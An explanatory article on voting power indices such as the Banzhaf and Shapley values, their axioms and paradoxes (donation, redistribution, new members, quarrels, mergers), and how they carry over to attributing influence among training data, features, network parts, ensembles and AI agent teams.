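# Voting power indices as measures of influence in AI systems, and which of their paradoxes carry over

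## What does a power index measure, and how can an AI system be treated as a vote?

A power index is a number that measures how much influence a member of a voting body has over its decisions. Mathematicians, lawyers and political scientists developed these indices to study councils, parliaments and shareholder meetings, where members often hold different numbers of votes. The best known are the Banzhaf index and the Shapley-Shubik index. Each has a more general form, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value, which applies wherever someone can score what each group of participants achieves together. Machine learning researchers can therefore use the same formulas to measure the influence of training data, input features, parts of neural networks, models that vote as a group and AI agents that work as a team.

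Voting theorists need an index because vote share is a poor guide to influence. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) gives the example of a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and pass proposals by simple majority. No member can pass a proposal alone, but any two can, so all three have equal influence even though the largest has more than three times the votes of the smallest.

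### Votes as games

In game theory, the council's members are the players, and a coalition is any subset of them. Players in the coalition are treated as present (here, voting yes) and the rest as absent (voting no). A value function v gives each coalition S a number v(S), which in a vote is 1 if S can pass a proposal and 0 if it cannot. The voting rule is a simple game if the empty coalition loses, the coalition of all players wins, and adding a player never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. This last condition makes the game monotone, which means that adding players never lowers a coalition's value.

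Many voting rules give each player a weight and set a quota, and a coalition wins when its weights add up to at least the quota. The usual notation puts the quota first, so the council is [51; 48, 37, 15]. It can also be written as [2; 1, 1, 1], because the winning coalitions are the same and an index depends only on those. Some rules that are stated without weights can be rewritten with them. The UN Security Council needs nine yes votes out of fifteen and no veto from its five permanent members. Abstentions aside, this is equivalent to a quota of 39 with a weight of 7 for each permanent member and 1 for each of the others. Other rules cannot be expressed with one set of weights and one quota. Napel's examples include the qualified majority rule of the Council of the EU and the American system of House, Senate and President.

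A player has a swing when a coalition loses without that player and wins with them. In the council, each member has two swings, one with each of the other two members as sole ally. A player with no swings is a dummy player. In the game [5; 3, 3, 1], the two large players have 6 votes together and win with or without the small player. Either large player and the small player have only 4 votes and lose. The small player is therefore a dummy, despite holding a seventh of the votes. If the quota drops from 5 to 4, any two players win, and the small player has as many swings as each of the others.

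### The four formulas

All the main indices start from the marginal contribution of a player i to a coalition S that does not contain i:

v(S with i) − v(S)

In a simple game this is 1 when i has a swing and 0 otherwise. Let n be the number of players. There are then 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions that i could join, and the Banzhaf value is the plain average over them:

Banzhaf value of i = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × sum over all S without i of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

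For a vote, the Banzhaf value of i is the probability that i decides the outcome if everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin. If i tosses a coin too, the probability that i ends up on the winning side is one half plus half the Banzhaf value. Each member of the 48/37/15 council has a Banzhaf value of 2/4, and so ends up on the winning side with probability 3/4.

Banzhaf values do not usually add up to 1. The normalised Banzhaf index forces them to, by dividing each player's value by the total:

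Normalised Banzhaf index of i = Banzhaf value of i / sum of the Banzhaf values of all players

The Shapley value takes a different average. Imagine that the players join one at a time, in random order, and credit each with the change in value at the moment of joining. The Shapley value is the average credit over all n! orders. Grouping the orders by which players come before i gives the usual formula, where s is the number of players in S:

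Shapley value of i = sum over all S without i of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

In a simple game this is the Shapley-Shubik index, the share of orders in which player i turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

The simplest score of all looks at one coalition only. The leave-one-out score is the value lost when i leaves and everybody else stays. With N for the coalition of all players:

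Leave-one-out score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

The four measures give different results even in a small game. In [3; 2, 1, 1], player A has two votes and players B and C have one each. The winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC. A has a swing when it joins B, C or both, so it has three swings out of a possible four. B has one swing, when it joins A, and so does C. The Shapley value uses the six orders in which the players can join. A is pivotal in the four orders where it comes second or third, B is pivotal in the order A, B, C, and C is pivotal in the order A, C, B. For the leave-one-out score, the full coalition loses if A leaves but still wins if B or C leaves.

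| Score | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every score ranks A highest, but A's score is three times B's under the Banzhaf value and four times B's under the Shapley value. Leave-one-out gives B and C zero, although neither is a dummy.

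### Why the scores differ: coalition size

The disagreement comes entirely from how much weight each score puts on coalitions of each size. Take A's marginal contributions in the same game and average them within each size. A adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 on average to a coalition of one, and 1 to the coalition of two. For B the averages are 0, 1/2 and 0. Now apply these weights:

| Score | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | A | B |
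|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley value gives equal total weight to each coalition size, whereas the Banzhaf value gives equal weight to each coalition and so favours middling sizes, which have the most coalitions. The difference is slight with three players, but machine learning games can have thousands. With 1,000 training examples, the Banzhaf value puts nearly all its weight on coalitions of between 450 and 550 examples, while the Shapley value puts a tenth of its weight on coalitions of fewer than 100.

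Any score of this kind is a semivalue, which is an average of marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes each semivalue as a probability distribution over coalition sizes, which is uniform for the Shapley value, binomial for the Banzhaf value and concentrated entirely on the largest size for leave-one-out. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) explains how to estimate a semivalue by repeatedly drawing a size from its distribution, drawing a random coalition of that size and recording the marginal contribution. The normalised Banzhaf index is not a semivalue, because its denominator changes from game to game.

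Semivalues capture only part of the information in a game. A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 free numbers, one for each non-empty coalition. Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, restates a known result that all semivalues together extract only n² − n + 1 of them, which for ten players means 91 out of 1,023. Fried also checked all 7,579 simple games with five players and found voting rules that have identical scores under every semivalue even though they differ in structure, not only in the names of the players.

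Three older indices fall outside the family because they count only some coalitions or split the credit within each one. The Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel indices count only minimal winning coalitions, those in which every member is needed to win.

- The Deegan-Packel index treats every minimal winning coalition as equally likely and divides one unit of credit equally among its members.
- The Holler-Packel index gives every member of a minimal winning coalition a full unit, and then rescales so that the scores add up to 1.
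- The Johnston index takes every winning coalition that has at least one necessary member, splits one unit among those necessary members, and rescales.

An index that counts only minimal winning coalitions can rank a lighter voter above a heavier one. In Napel's example [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the Holler-Packel index gives 2/15 to the player with 20 votes and 3/15 to each player with 15. The Banzhaf and Shapley values never do this in a weighted game.

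### The axioms

Game theorists usually compare indices by the axioms they satisfy. Four of them matter most here.

- Dummy: a player whose marginal contribution is zero to every coalition scores zero.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same score.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's score in it is the same weighted sum of that player's scores in the two.
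- Efficiency: the scores of all players add up to v(N), or to v(N) − v(∅) when the empty coalition has some value of its own.

| Score | Dummy | Symmetry | Linearity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | yes | yes | no | yes, for votes |
| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Leave-one-out score | yes | yes | yes | no |

The Shapley value is the only score that meets all four. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to power indices for explaining AI, gives a counterexample showing that leave-one-out violates efficiency. If three players win only when all three are present, each scores 1, so the scores add up to 3 in a game worth 1. Without the efficiency requirement, the other semivalues also qualify. According to Fried, the semivalues are exactly the scores that meet linearity, anonymity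 (renaming the players changes nothing), positivity (a player who never lowers the value cannot score below zero) and a slightly stronger dummy axiom, under which a player who adds the same fixed amount to every coalition scores that amount.

For votes, the transfer property replaces linearity, because the sum of two yes-or-no games can take the value 2 and so may not be a yes-or-no game. Any two voting rules can be combined into one rule that requires a win under both and another that requires a win under at least one. The transfer property holds if a player's scores under these two new rules always have the same sum as the player's scores under the original two. The Banzhaf and Shapley values both have this property, but the normalised Banzhaf value does not. Napel adds that the normalised score can no longer be read as a probability, and advises using it with care.

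Efficiency is the contentious axiom, because it only makes sense if power is a fixed quantity for the players to share. In a committee of three, each member's Shapley value is 1/3 whether the committee decides by majority or by unanimity. The Banzhaf value is 1/2 under majority and 1/4 under unanimity, which fits the intuition that a single yes vote achieves less when everyone else must also agree. In *Voting Power Measurement*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) trace the disagreement to two ideas of power. They regard the Banzhaf value as a measure of influence over whether a proposal passes, and the Shapley-Shubik index, as Shapley and Shubik conceived it, as a measure of a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. They complain that scholars kept treating influence as something to be divided.

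Their example of the resulting error starts with the game [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], in which the first voter has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and a normalised index of 1/3. If the fourth voter is given a vote, the game becomes [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], and the first voter's Banzhaf value rises to 3/8 while the normalised index falls to 1/4. The first voter now decides more outcomes but has a smaller share of a larger total. Anyone who compared the two voting rules by the normalised index alone would wrongly conclude that the first voter had lost power.

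The same choice comes up in AI. Breaking a prediction down into parts that add up to it requires efficiency, but ranking training examples does not. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, observe that many researchers have reconsidered the axiom, since a model's performance is not a sum of money to be distributed.

### A history of reinvention

Luther Martin, a delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, worried that large states would have more power than their size justified, and made a rough attempt to measure it. The first scientific treatment came from Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, who in 1946 defined a voter's power as the amount by which the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. This differs from the Banzhaf value only by a factor of two. Penrose was motivated by the newly founded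 United Nations, but hardly anyone took up his work. Lloyd Shapley published his value for general cooperative games in 1953, and a year later he and Martin Shubik applied it to legislatures in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They claimed that any other scheme would conflict with symmetry or with additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums. Felsenthal and Machover point out that the proof covers cooperative games in general and does not carry over to votes; Pradeep Dubey supplied a correct version in 1975 using the transfer property. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, arrived at Penrose's idea independently in 1965, after the US Supreme Court had ruled that votes should count equally and some legislatures had turned to weighted voting to comply. He counted swings, and his followers added the normalisation. Douglas Rae in 1969 and James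 Coleman in 1971 reinvented much of the same work. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) surveys the value's use in feature selection, explanation, data valuation, the pruning of ensembles and multi-agent learning.

### From voters to components

To apply an index to an AI system, you have to define a game by deciding who the players are, what it means for a player to be absent, and what number the value function returns. These are the usual choices for the five kinds of system in which researchers use the indices.

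| System | Players | What absence means | What v(S) returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Training examples | The model trains without the example | Accuracy, or negative loss, on a fixed validation set |
| Input features | Columns, words or pixels of an input | The model's input lacks the feature's actual value | The prediction, or a measure of its variance or uncertainty |
| Network parts | Neurons, filters or expert sub-networks | The researcher removes or deactivates the part | Accuracy, or the output itself |
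| Ensembles | Classifiers that vote on a label | The vote does not count | How often the remaining vote is correct |
| Agent teams | AI agents with separate roles | The researcher masks or removes the agent's work | The team's score on the task |

Removing a member from an ensemble is straightforward, since one just leaves its vote out of the count. Removing training data is also clear in principle, but it takes a lot of compute because every coalition requires a new training run. *From Points to Coalitions* (2025) sets up the standard version, in which a training procedure turns each subset of the data into a model and a metric on a fixed validation set scores the model. The game is still not fully specified until someone decides what the model should be when the subset has only two or three examples.

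Features are harder to treat as voters. In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a coalition of features is a partial observation of the input. Most models cannot run on a partial input, so the missing features have to be filled in, for instance with values drawn from other inputs. The choice of value function v also depends on the question. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) lists value functions that return a prediction, the model's variance or a measure of its uncertainty, and a feature can matter a great deal for one of these and hardly at all for another.

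A part of a network is made absent by switching it off, which neuroscientists call a lesion. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) switched off combinations of neurons in small digit classifiers, filters in an image generator, and experts in the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral's experts are 256 sub-networks, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. The researchers then estimated each part's Shapley value from the effect on accuracy or on the output.

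Measuring an agent's influence also requires choosing whether to run the team again without that agent or edit the record of a finished run. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) edits the record for the agents that carry out subtasks. It masks one agent's work, keeps the other agents and the environment unchanged, and takes the drop in the accuracy reward as that agent's credit. The paper presents this as an approximation of the Shapley value, but by the formulas above it is a leave-one-out score, since it removes one agent from the full team and considers no smaller coalition.

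### What changes when the game is not a vote

Most of these games have numerical outcomes rather than yes-or-no ones. Accuracy can be any number between 0 and 1, and a prediction or a negative loss can lie outside that range. The formulas for the Banzhaf value, the Shapley value and the leave-one-out score still work because they only need differences between values. But swings and winning coalitions do not carry over, and the Banzhaf value is no longer the probability of being decisive. It is the average change a player makes by joining a random coalition. The empty coalition may also have a nonzero value. If an untrained model is right half the time and the trained one is right 92 per cent of the time, the Shapley values of the training examples add up to the difference, 42 percentage points.

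Many of the games are also not monotone, which is a larger departure from voting theory. An extra component can make an AI system worse, whereas an extra yes vote cannot defeat a proposal. Dixit and colleagues found that Mixtral, which solved about 65 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, became slightly more accurate when they removed the expert with the lowest score on arithmetic. For teams of agents, *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) interprets a negative Shapley value as a sign that the system performs better without the agent.

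Ensembles are the clearest example of an AI system that closely resembles a vote but still breaks the rules of a simple game. Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, study classifiers that each cast one vote for a label, with ties broken at random. With two possible labels, a coalition is worth 1 if its majority is correct, 1/2 if it ties and 0 if its majority is wrong; the empty coalition is worth 0. For a whole test set, a coalition's value is its average over the test examples, and by linearity each classifier's power score is also an average over those examples. They prove that the game is not monotone.

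An example with three classifiers shows why. Suppose P and Q are correct and R is wrong. P alone is worth 1, but P with R is a tie, worth 1/2, so adding R lowers the value by 1/2. Adding R to Q has the same effect, and adding it to the empty coalition or to P and Q together changes nothing. R's Banzhaf value is (0 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0) / 4 = −1/4, while P and Q get 1/2 each. The Shapley values are 7/12 for P and for Q and −1/6 for R, which add up to 1 as efficiency requires. R's leave-one-out score is 0, because the majority is correct with or without R.

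Negative scores are a particular problem for the normalised Banzhaf index. In this game, P and Q would each get two thirds and R would get minus one third. These numbers add up to 1, but they can't be read as shares because one is negative. In a game where the positive and negative Banzhaf values cancel, calculating the index would mean dividing by zero.

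## Can a voter gain power by giving votes away?

Even in ordinary votes, where no score is negative, dividing by the total can make a voter look more powerful after giving votes away.

The voters in the game [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1] are A, B, C, D and E. Nothing passes without A, because the other four have only 6 votes between them. A can win with B, or with C, D and E together. If A gives one vote to B and the quota stays at 8, the game becomes [8; 4, 4, 1, 1, 1]. A coalition then wins only if it contains both A and B, so the three small voters become dummies.

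| | A | B | C, D and E, each | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swings before | 9 | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Swings after | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Banzhaf value before | 9/16 | 7/16 | 1/16 | 19/16 |
| Banzhaf value after | 8/16 | 8/16 | 0 | 1 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index before | 9/19 | 7/19 | 1/19 | 1 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index after | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley-Shubik index before | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1 |
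| Shapley-Shubik index after | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

A's normalised Banzhaf index rises from 0.474 to 0.5, while A's other two scores fall. Felsenthal and Machover (1995) named this the donation paradox in *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power* and showed that the normalised Banzhaf and Johnston indices are subject to it but the Shapley-Shubik index is not. Holler and Napel report in *Monotonicity of Power and Power Measures* that the Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel indices are also subject to it.

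### Where the gain comes from

Only one coalition's result changes in this example. A, C, D and E together had exactly 8 votes, enough to win, and now have 7. The coalition needed all four members to win, so each of them loses a swing. B gains one, because the other four now need B to win. The total number of swings therefore falls from 19 to 16. A goes from 9 swings to 8, but its share of the total rises from 9/19 to 1/2.

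A donor's share of all swings rises whenever its own swings fall by a smaller proportion than the total. The larger share does not benefit the donor. If all five voters vote by coin toss, A's chance of being on the winning side falls from 25/32 to 24/32 after the donation.

*A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2005) proves that giving votes to another voter can never raise the donor's Banzhaf value or Shapley-Shubik index. The proof compares the games before and after the donation, one coalition at a time. Let A be the donor, B the recipient and S any coalition that A could join.

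- If S contains B, then S has more votes than before, but S with A has the same number, because the donated votes have only moved from one member to another. S may now win without A, which would cost A a swing. It cannot give A a new one.
- If S does not contain B, then S has the same votes as before and S with A has fewer. S with A may now lose, and again A can only lose a swing.

So A already had every swing it has after the donation. This means A cannot raise any score that adds up a voter's swings with fixed, non-negative weights, including leave-one-out and every other semivalue. Laruelle and Valenciano's result holds for any probabilities of the different ways of voting, not just those from fair coin tosses, as long as the donation does not change how people vote.

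A voter can gain power by giving votes away under the normalised Banzhaf index because the index divides by the total number of swings, which the donation changes. Shapley-Shubik scores also add up to 1 but need no such division, so making scores add up to 1 does not by itself cause the paradox.

The paradox can also occur with indices that don't count swings, such as the average weight index studied in *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (Kaniovski and Kurz, 2018). This index averages each voter's weight over all the sets of weights that describe a given voting rule, add up to 1 and give every dummy zero. In [13; 9, 4, 3, 2, 1], if the largest voter gives one vote to the second largest, its average weight index rises from 0.518 to 0.535, while its normalised Banzhaf index falls, as expected, from 11/21 to 1/2. An index can therefore avoid the paradox in one game and show it in another,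 so a single game without the paradox is weak evidence that the index avoids it in general.

### Redistribution among several voters

When more than two voters' weights change, a voter can lose weight and gain power under the Shapley-Shubik index too. Fischer and Schotter (1978), in *The inevitability of the "paradox of redistribution"*, change the game [70; 55, 35, 10] to [70; 50, 25, 25]. The first voter loses 5 votes, but its normalised Banzhaf index rises from 1/2 to 3/5 and its Shapley-Shubik index from 1/2 to 2/3.

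Here the first voter's Banzhaf value also rises, from 1/2 to 3/4, so normalising does not explain the gain. Splitting the redistribution into two steps shows the cause. The first voter starts by giving 5 votes to the third. The game is now [70; 50, 35, 15], which has the same winning coalitions as before, so nobody's power changes. Then the second voter gives 10 votes to the third. The first voter could previously win only with the second, but can now win with either of the others. All of its gain comes from a transfer between two other voters. For this reason, Felsenthal and Machover argue that redistribution is not really paradoxical, and that only a single transfer from one voter to another is a fair test.

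Fischer and Schotter also ask whether any distribution of votes is safe from the effect. Some three-voter distributions are, such as the one in [70; 55, 23, 22], where no reallocation can give a voter less weight and more power. With six or more voters, no distribution is safe under the normalised Banzhaf index, whatever the quota.

The proof starts from the fact that the scores add up to 1, so the weakest of six voters can have at most 1/6. Someone who controls the other voters' weights can always raise this voter to at least 1/5, however few votes it has. Fischer and Schotter's example has eight voters and a quota of 70 per cent, and the target has 1 per cent of the votes. One of the others gets 69.25 per cent, a second gets 29.25 per cent and the remaining five get 0.1 per cent each. The largest voter cannot reach the quota even with all five of the smallest. It needs either the voter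 with 29.25 per cent or the voter with 1 per cent, so those two have equal power, 1/5 each. Because this works for any positive weight, the target can give up some of its votes and still end up with more power.

Under the Shapley-Shubik index, the same arrangement guarantees the target only 1/6, which is certain to be an improvement only with at least seven voters. Under simple majority rule, the target can reach 1/3 on either index, so four voters are enough.

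Giving every voter a veto prevents the reverse effect, in which a voter gains weight and loses power. Each voter then scores 1/n on both indices. A voter who receives more votes keeps the veto, and a voter with a veto always scores at least 1/n.

Holler and Napel remark that no existing measure guarantees that gaining weight won't reduce a voter's power. The leave-one-out score does so trivially, because with a fixed quota and total weight, whether the others can win by themselves depends only on the voter's own weight. The score avoids the effect because it leaves out the smaller coalitions in which new partners become useful.

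### New members

Luxembourg is the standard example of a voter who gains power when others join. *Switching-Algebraic Calculation of Banzhaf Voting Indices* (Rushdi and Rushdi, 2023) works through the numbers for the Council of the European Economic Community. In 1958 the Council's rule was [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], with a quota of 12 and 4 votes each for France, West Germany and Italy, 2 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and 1 for Luxembourg. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so any coalition of them that fell short of 12 fell short by at least 2. Luxembourg's single vote could therefore never turn a losing coalition into a winning one, and it had none of the 21 swings.

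Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, and the rule became [41; 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2]. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 per cent, while the quota stayed at about 71 per cent of the total. But Luxembourg now had a swing whenever the other members voting yes had 39 or 40 votes. The four largest members together had 40, and so did any three of them with Belgium and the Netherlands, which gave Luxembourg five of the 317 swings across all members.

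The enlargement also changed the old members' weights. Luxembourg's doubled, while those of the other five grew by a factor of 2.5. Steven Brams and Paul Affuso's original 1976 definition of the paradox of new members requires the old members to keep the votes they had. Felsenthal and Machover give a cleaner case, which Holler and Napel discuss. Four voters hold 30, 30, 30 and 10 per cent of the votes, and a coalition needs 51 per cent to win. The fourth voter is a dummy, meaning that its vote can never change the result. A fifth voter then joins with half of all the votes, which halves the shares of the first four. The fourth voter now has only 5 per cent but can win with the newcomer. Felsenthal and Machover argue that any reasonable index has to show an increase in the fourth voter's power, and it is hard to disagree, since its vote can now change the result.

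Holler and Napel point out that the paradox of new members is redistribution in another form, since the newcomer can be treated as a member who was there all along with no votes. Fischer and Schotter make the same connection and cite Joseph Raanan's proof that every index satisfying four reasonable axioms shows the paradox. They conclude that it is a property of power itself, not a defect of the formulas.

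### Quarrels

D. Marc Kilgour in 1974 and Brams in 1975 described voters who seem to gain by refusing to cooperate. The game [5; 3, 2, 2] has the same winning coalitions as the earlier example [3; 2, 1, 1], namely AB, AC and ABC, so B's normalised Banzhaf index is again 1/5. If B and C quarrel and refuse to join the same coalition, and we therefore remove ABC from the winning coalitions, A has two swings instead of three. B and C still have one each, so B's index rises to 1/4.

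B has gained no swings. As in the donation example, the total has shrunk, this time from five to four. The Shapley-Shubik index behaves the same way if it is rescaled to count only the orders of joining that the quarrel allows. B is pivotal in one of the six orders, both before and after the quarrel. The quarrel rules out the two orders in which B and C both join before A, leaving four, so B's score rises from 1/6 to 1/4. Without the rescaling, B's score stays at 1/6.

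Felsenthal and Machover objected that striking out coalitions may leave something that is no longer a voting rule. In this example, A and B can pass a proposal but lose if C supports it too. Laruelle and Valenciano avoid the problem by changing the rule so that C always counts as voting the opposite way to B. Exactly one of B and C then counts as a yes in every vote, which is all the support A needs, so A becomes a dictator and B loses its only swing. Laruelle and Valenciano prove that a quarrel modelled this way can never raise B's Banzhaf value or Shapley-Shubik index in any game.

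In a third version, the rule stays the same and C makes a habit of voting against B. This never raises B's chance of being on the winning side, but it can raise B's chance of being decisive, because C's habit changes how often each combination of votes occurs.

The table below applies the three main scores to the examples. The quarrel row uses the version that excludes the coalition of all three voters.

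| Change | Whose score | Banzhaf value | Normalised Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | The donor | 9/16 to 8/16 | 9/19 to 1/2 | 0.55 to 0.50 |
| Redistribution | The first voter, who loses weight | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/2 to 3/5 | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| New members | Luxembourg | 0 to 5/256 | 0 to 5/317 | 0 to 1/105 |
| Quarrel | One of the small voters | 1/4, unchanged | 1/5 to 1/4 | 1/6, unchanged, or 1/4 if rescaled |

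Redistribution and new members raise all three scores because they give the voter more opportunities to decide the outcome. The gains from the donation and the quarrel appear only after rescaling. The section "Do the paradoxes show that an index is wrong?" covers whether a failure of this kind should disqualify an index.

### How often the paradoxes occur

Fischer and Schotter used simulation to estimate how often redistribution effects occur. They drew two random sets of weights, one as the old distribution and one as the new, and checked whether any voter had lost weight but gained power. The frequency was as high as 30 per cent with six voters under simple majority rule, and it tended to grow with the number of voters over the small range they tried. It also varied with the quota and was lowest when the quota was about 70 per cent, but they had no simple explanation for this.

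With three voters and simple majority rule, either one voter has more than half the votes and all the power, or nobody does and all three have equal power. A voter can therefore gain power while losing weight only if another voter loses a majority. The exact probability of the paradox is 1/16, and the simulation produced it 617 times in 10,000 runs.

These figures describe drastic changes, since the new weights are unrelated to the old ones. Institutions usually adjust their weights more gently, but the effect has also occurred in practice. Fischer and Schotter report that a reallocation at the International Monetary Fund reduced the voting weight of 38 countries whose normalised Banzhaf index rose. The IMF planned to raise its required majority from 80 to 85 per cent at the same time. Fischer and Schotter note correctly that the paradox can occur without a change of quota, but this does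 not settle how many of the 38 countries would have gained power if the quota had stayed the same.

For new members, Holler and Napel quote Brams and Affuso's finding that the probabilities "are high in relatively small weighted voting bodies".

The redistribution figures don't show how often the donation paradox occurs, because a random redraw changes everyone's weight at once. With three voters, a donation cannot raise the donor's normalised Banzhaf index. This is because, as Fischer and Schotter observed, when one of three voters loses weight, that voter's normalised Banzhaf index rises if and only if their Shapley-Shubik index does, and a donor's Shapley-Shubik index never rises. For larger bodies, Freixas and Molinero (2010), in *Detection of Paradoxes of Power Indices for Simple Games*, used theoretical methods and computer experiments to study how often the paradox occurs under the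 Banzhaf, Johnston, Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel indices. They describe their answer as partial.

### What carries over to AI systems

What follows is inference from the formulas, not a finding from the machine learning literature.

A player can make a donation only if it has a weight that it can transfer to another player. A training example or a neuron usually has no such weight, because it is either present or absent. Classifiers with different numbers of votes do have one ("What do power indices say about committees of models?"). Companies that supply training data also have one if we treat each company as a player and let v(S) be the accuracy of a model trained on all the records that the companies in S hold. One company can then give some of its records to another.

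Laruelle and Valenciano's argument also works for this game, as long as extra records never reduce accuracy. After the donation, a coalition with both companies has the same records as before, one with only the donor has fewer, and one with only the recipient has more. The donor's marginal contributions therefore cannot rise, and neither can its Banzhaf and Shapley values.

Real data can be harmful, however, and a company can then gain by giving it away. Suppose a batch of mislabelled records lowers the model's accuracy by 3 percentage points whenever it is in the training set. A company that passes the batch to a competitor raises its own Banzhaf and Shapley values by 3 points and lowers the competitor's by the same amount. This is not a paradox, because the competitor now owns the data that does the damage. But if companies were paid according to their scores, they would have a reason to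 pass their worst records to others.

The effect of adding new members can occur without voting weights, so it carries over directly to AI systems. Suppose that a model has to predict whether two random bits differ. The first bit alone is useless, because the model is right only half the time. With both bits, the model is always right, and each bit has a Banzhaf value and a Shapley value of 25 percentage points. Adding the second bit therefore raises the first bit's value from zero to 25 points, although the first bit hasn't changed. Luxembourg similarly gained voting power when new members joined.

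Quarrels correspond to components that work separately but interfere with each other. The usual formulas handle this case better than a count of swings. If A works with B or with C but fails with both, B adds 1 when it joins A and subtracts 1 when it joins A and C. The interference lowers B's Banzhaf value from 1/4 to 0 and its Shapley value from 1/6 to −1/6. The count of swings in the voting example missed the harm because it did not include cases where a member turns a winning coalition into a losing one.

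In AI, the donation paradox is most likely to cause trouble through normalising, which can mislead even when no player gives anything away. People who work with models often convert importance scores into percentages of their total. Within a single game, this is harmless if the total is positive, because dividing every score by the same positive number preserves the ranking. A negative total would reverse the ranking. The percentages can mislead when someone compares them between two versions of a model, two datasets or two test sets.

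Outside voting, the Shapley value is not immune to this. In a vote the full coalition is always worth 1, so a Shapley-Shubik score is already a share, but the total can vary between AI models. The features of one model might together add 40 percentage points of accuracy over guessing, and those of its successor only 20. Suppose a feature has a Shapley value of 10 points in the first model and 9 in the second. It contributes less than before, but its share of the total has risen from 25 to 45 per cent. Anyone who wants to know whether the feature has become more useful should compare the Shapley values rather than the shares.

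## What happens to the scores when players merge or split?

Shares are also hard to compare when the number of players changes, as it does when one voter takes over another's votes. In the game [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], the largest voter can win with the second largest or with all five small voters, and it has 33 of the 69 swings. If it takes over a small voter's vote, as when one shareholder buys another's stock, the game becomes [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1].

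| Score of the largest voter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Swings | 33 of 69 | 17 of 36 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 0.478 | 0.472 |
| Banzhaf value | 33/64 | 34/64 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 0.524 | 0.533 |

The largest voter gains a vote, but its normalised Banzhaf index falls. Felsenthal and Machover call this the bloc paradox in *Annexations and Alliances* (2000). The simplest example they had found earlier had 13 voters. The seven-voter example comes from *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014).

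The swing counts before and after the merger are not directly comparable, because a game with one fewer voter has half as many coalitions. Banzhaf values put them on the same scale. The largest voter's value rises from 33/64 to 34/64, the second largest voter's falls from 31/64 to 30/64, and each remaining small voter's doubles from 1/64 to 2/64. A small voter decides the outcome only when the second largest votes no and everyone else votes yes, which is more likely after the merger because one fewer voter has to vote yes. The sum of the values grows by 4.3 per cent, from 69/64 to 72/64, but the largest voter's value grows by only 3 per cent, so its share shrinks.

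Absorbing another voter never lowers a voter's Banzhaf value or Shapley-Shubik index. Aziz and colleagues give a short proof for the Shapley-Shubik index. If the absorbing voter is pivotal in any order of joining, the merged voter is still pivotal after the absorbed voter is deleted from that order, because the voters ahead of it still lose without it and win with it. The normalised Banzhaf index can fall, but never by more than half, and it cannot fall at all if the absorbed voter has at least as many votes as the absorbing voter.

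### Why pairs add up

The largest voter's new Banzhaf value, 34/64, is exactly the sum of its old value and the small voter's 1/64. This holds for any two players in any game, and game theorists call the property 2-efficiency:

Banzhaf value of a and b merged = Banzhaf value of a + Banzhaf value of b

To see why, let C be any coalition of the other players. The merged player adds v(C with a and b) − v(C). If a and b join C one at a time, their two contributions add up to this same amount in either order. The two orders together include all four contributions that a and b can make, since each player can join before or after the other, so the four contributions add up to twice the merged player's. Each separate player's Banzhaf value averages over twice as many coalitions as the merged player's does, so the factor of two cancels. This argument doesn't require yes-or-no outcomes or a monotone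 game, so 2-efficiency also applies when v is a model's accuracy.

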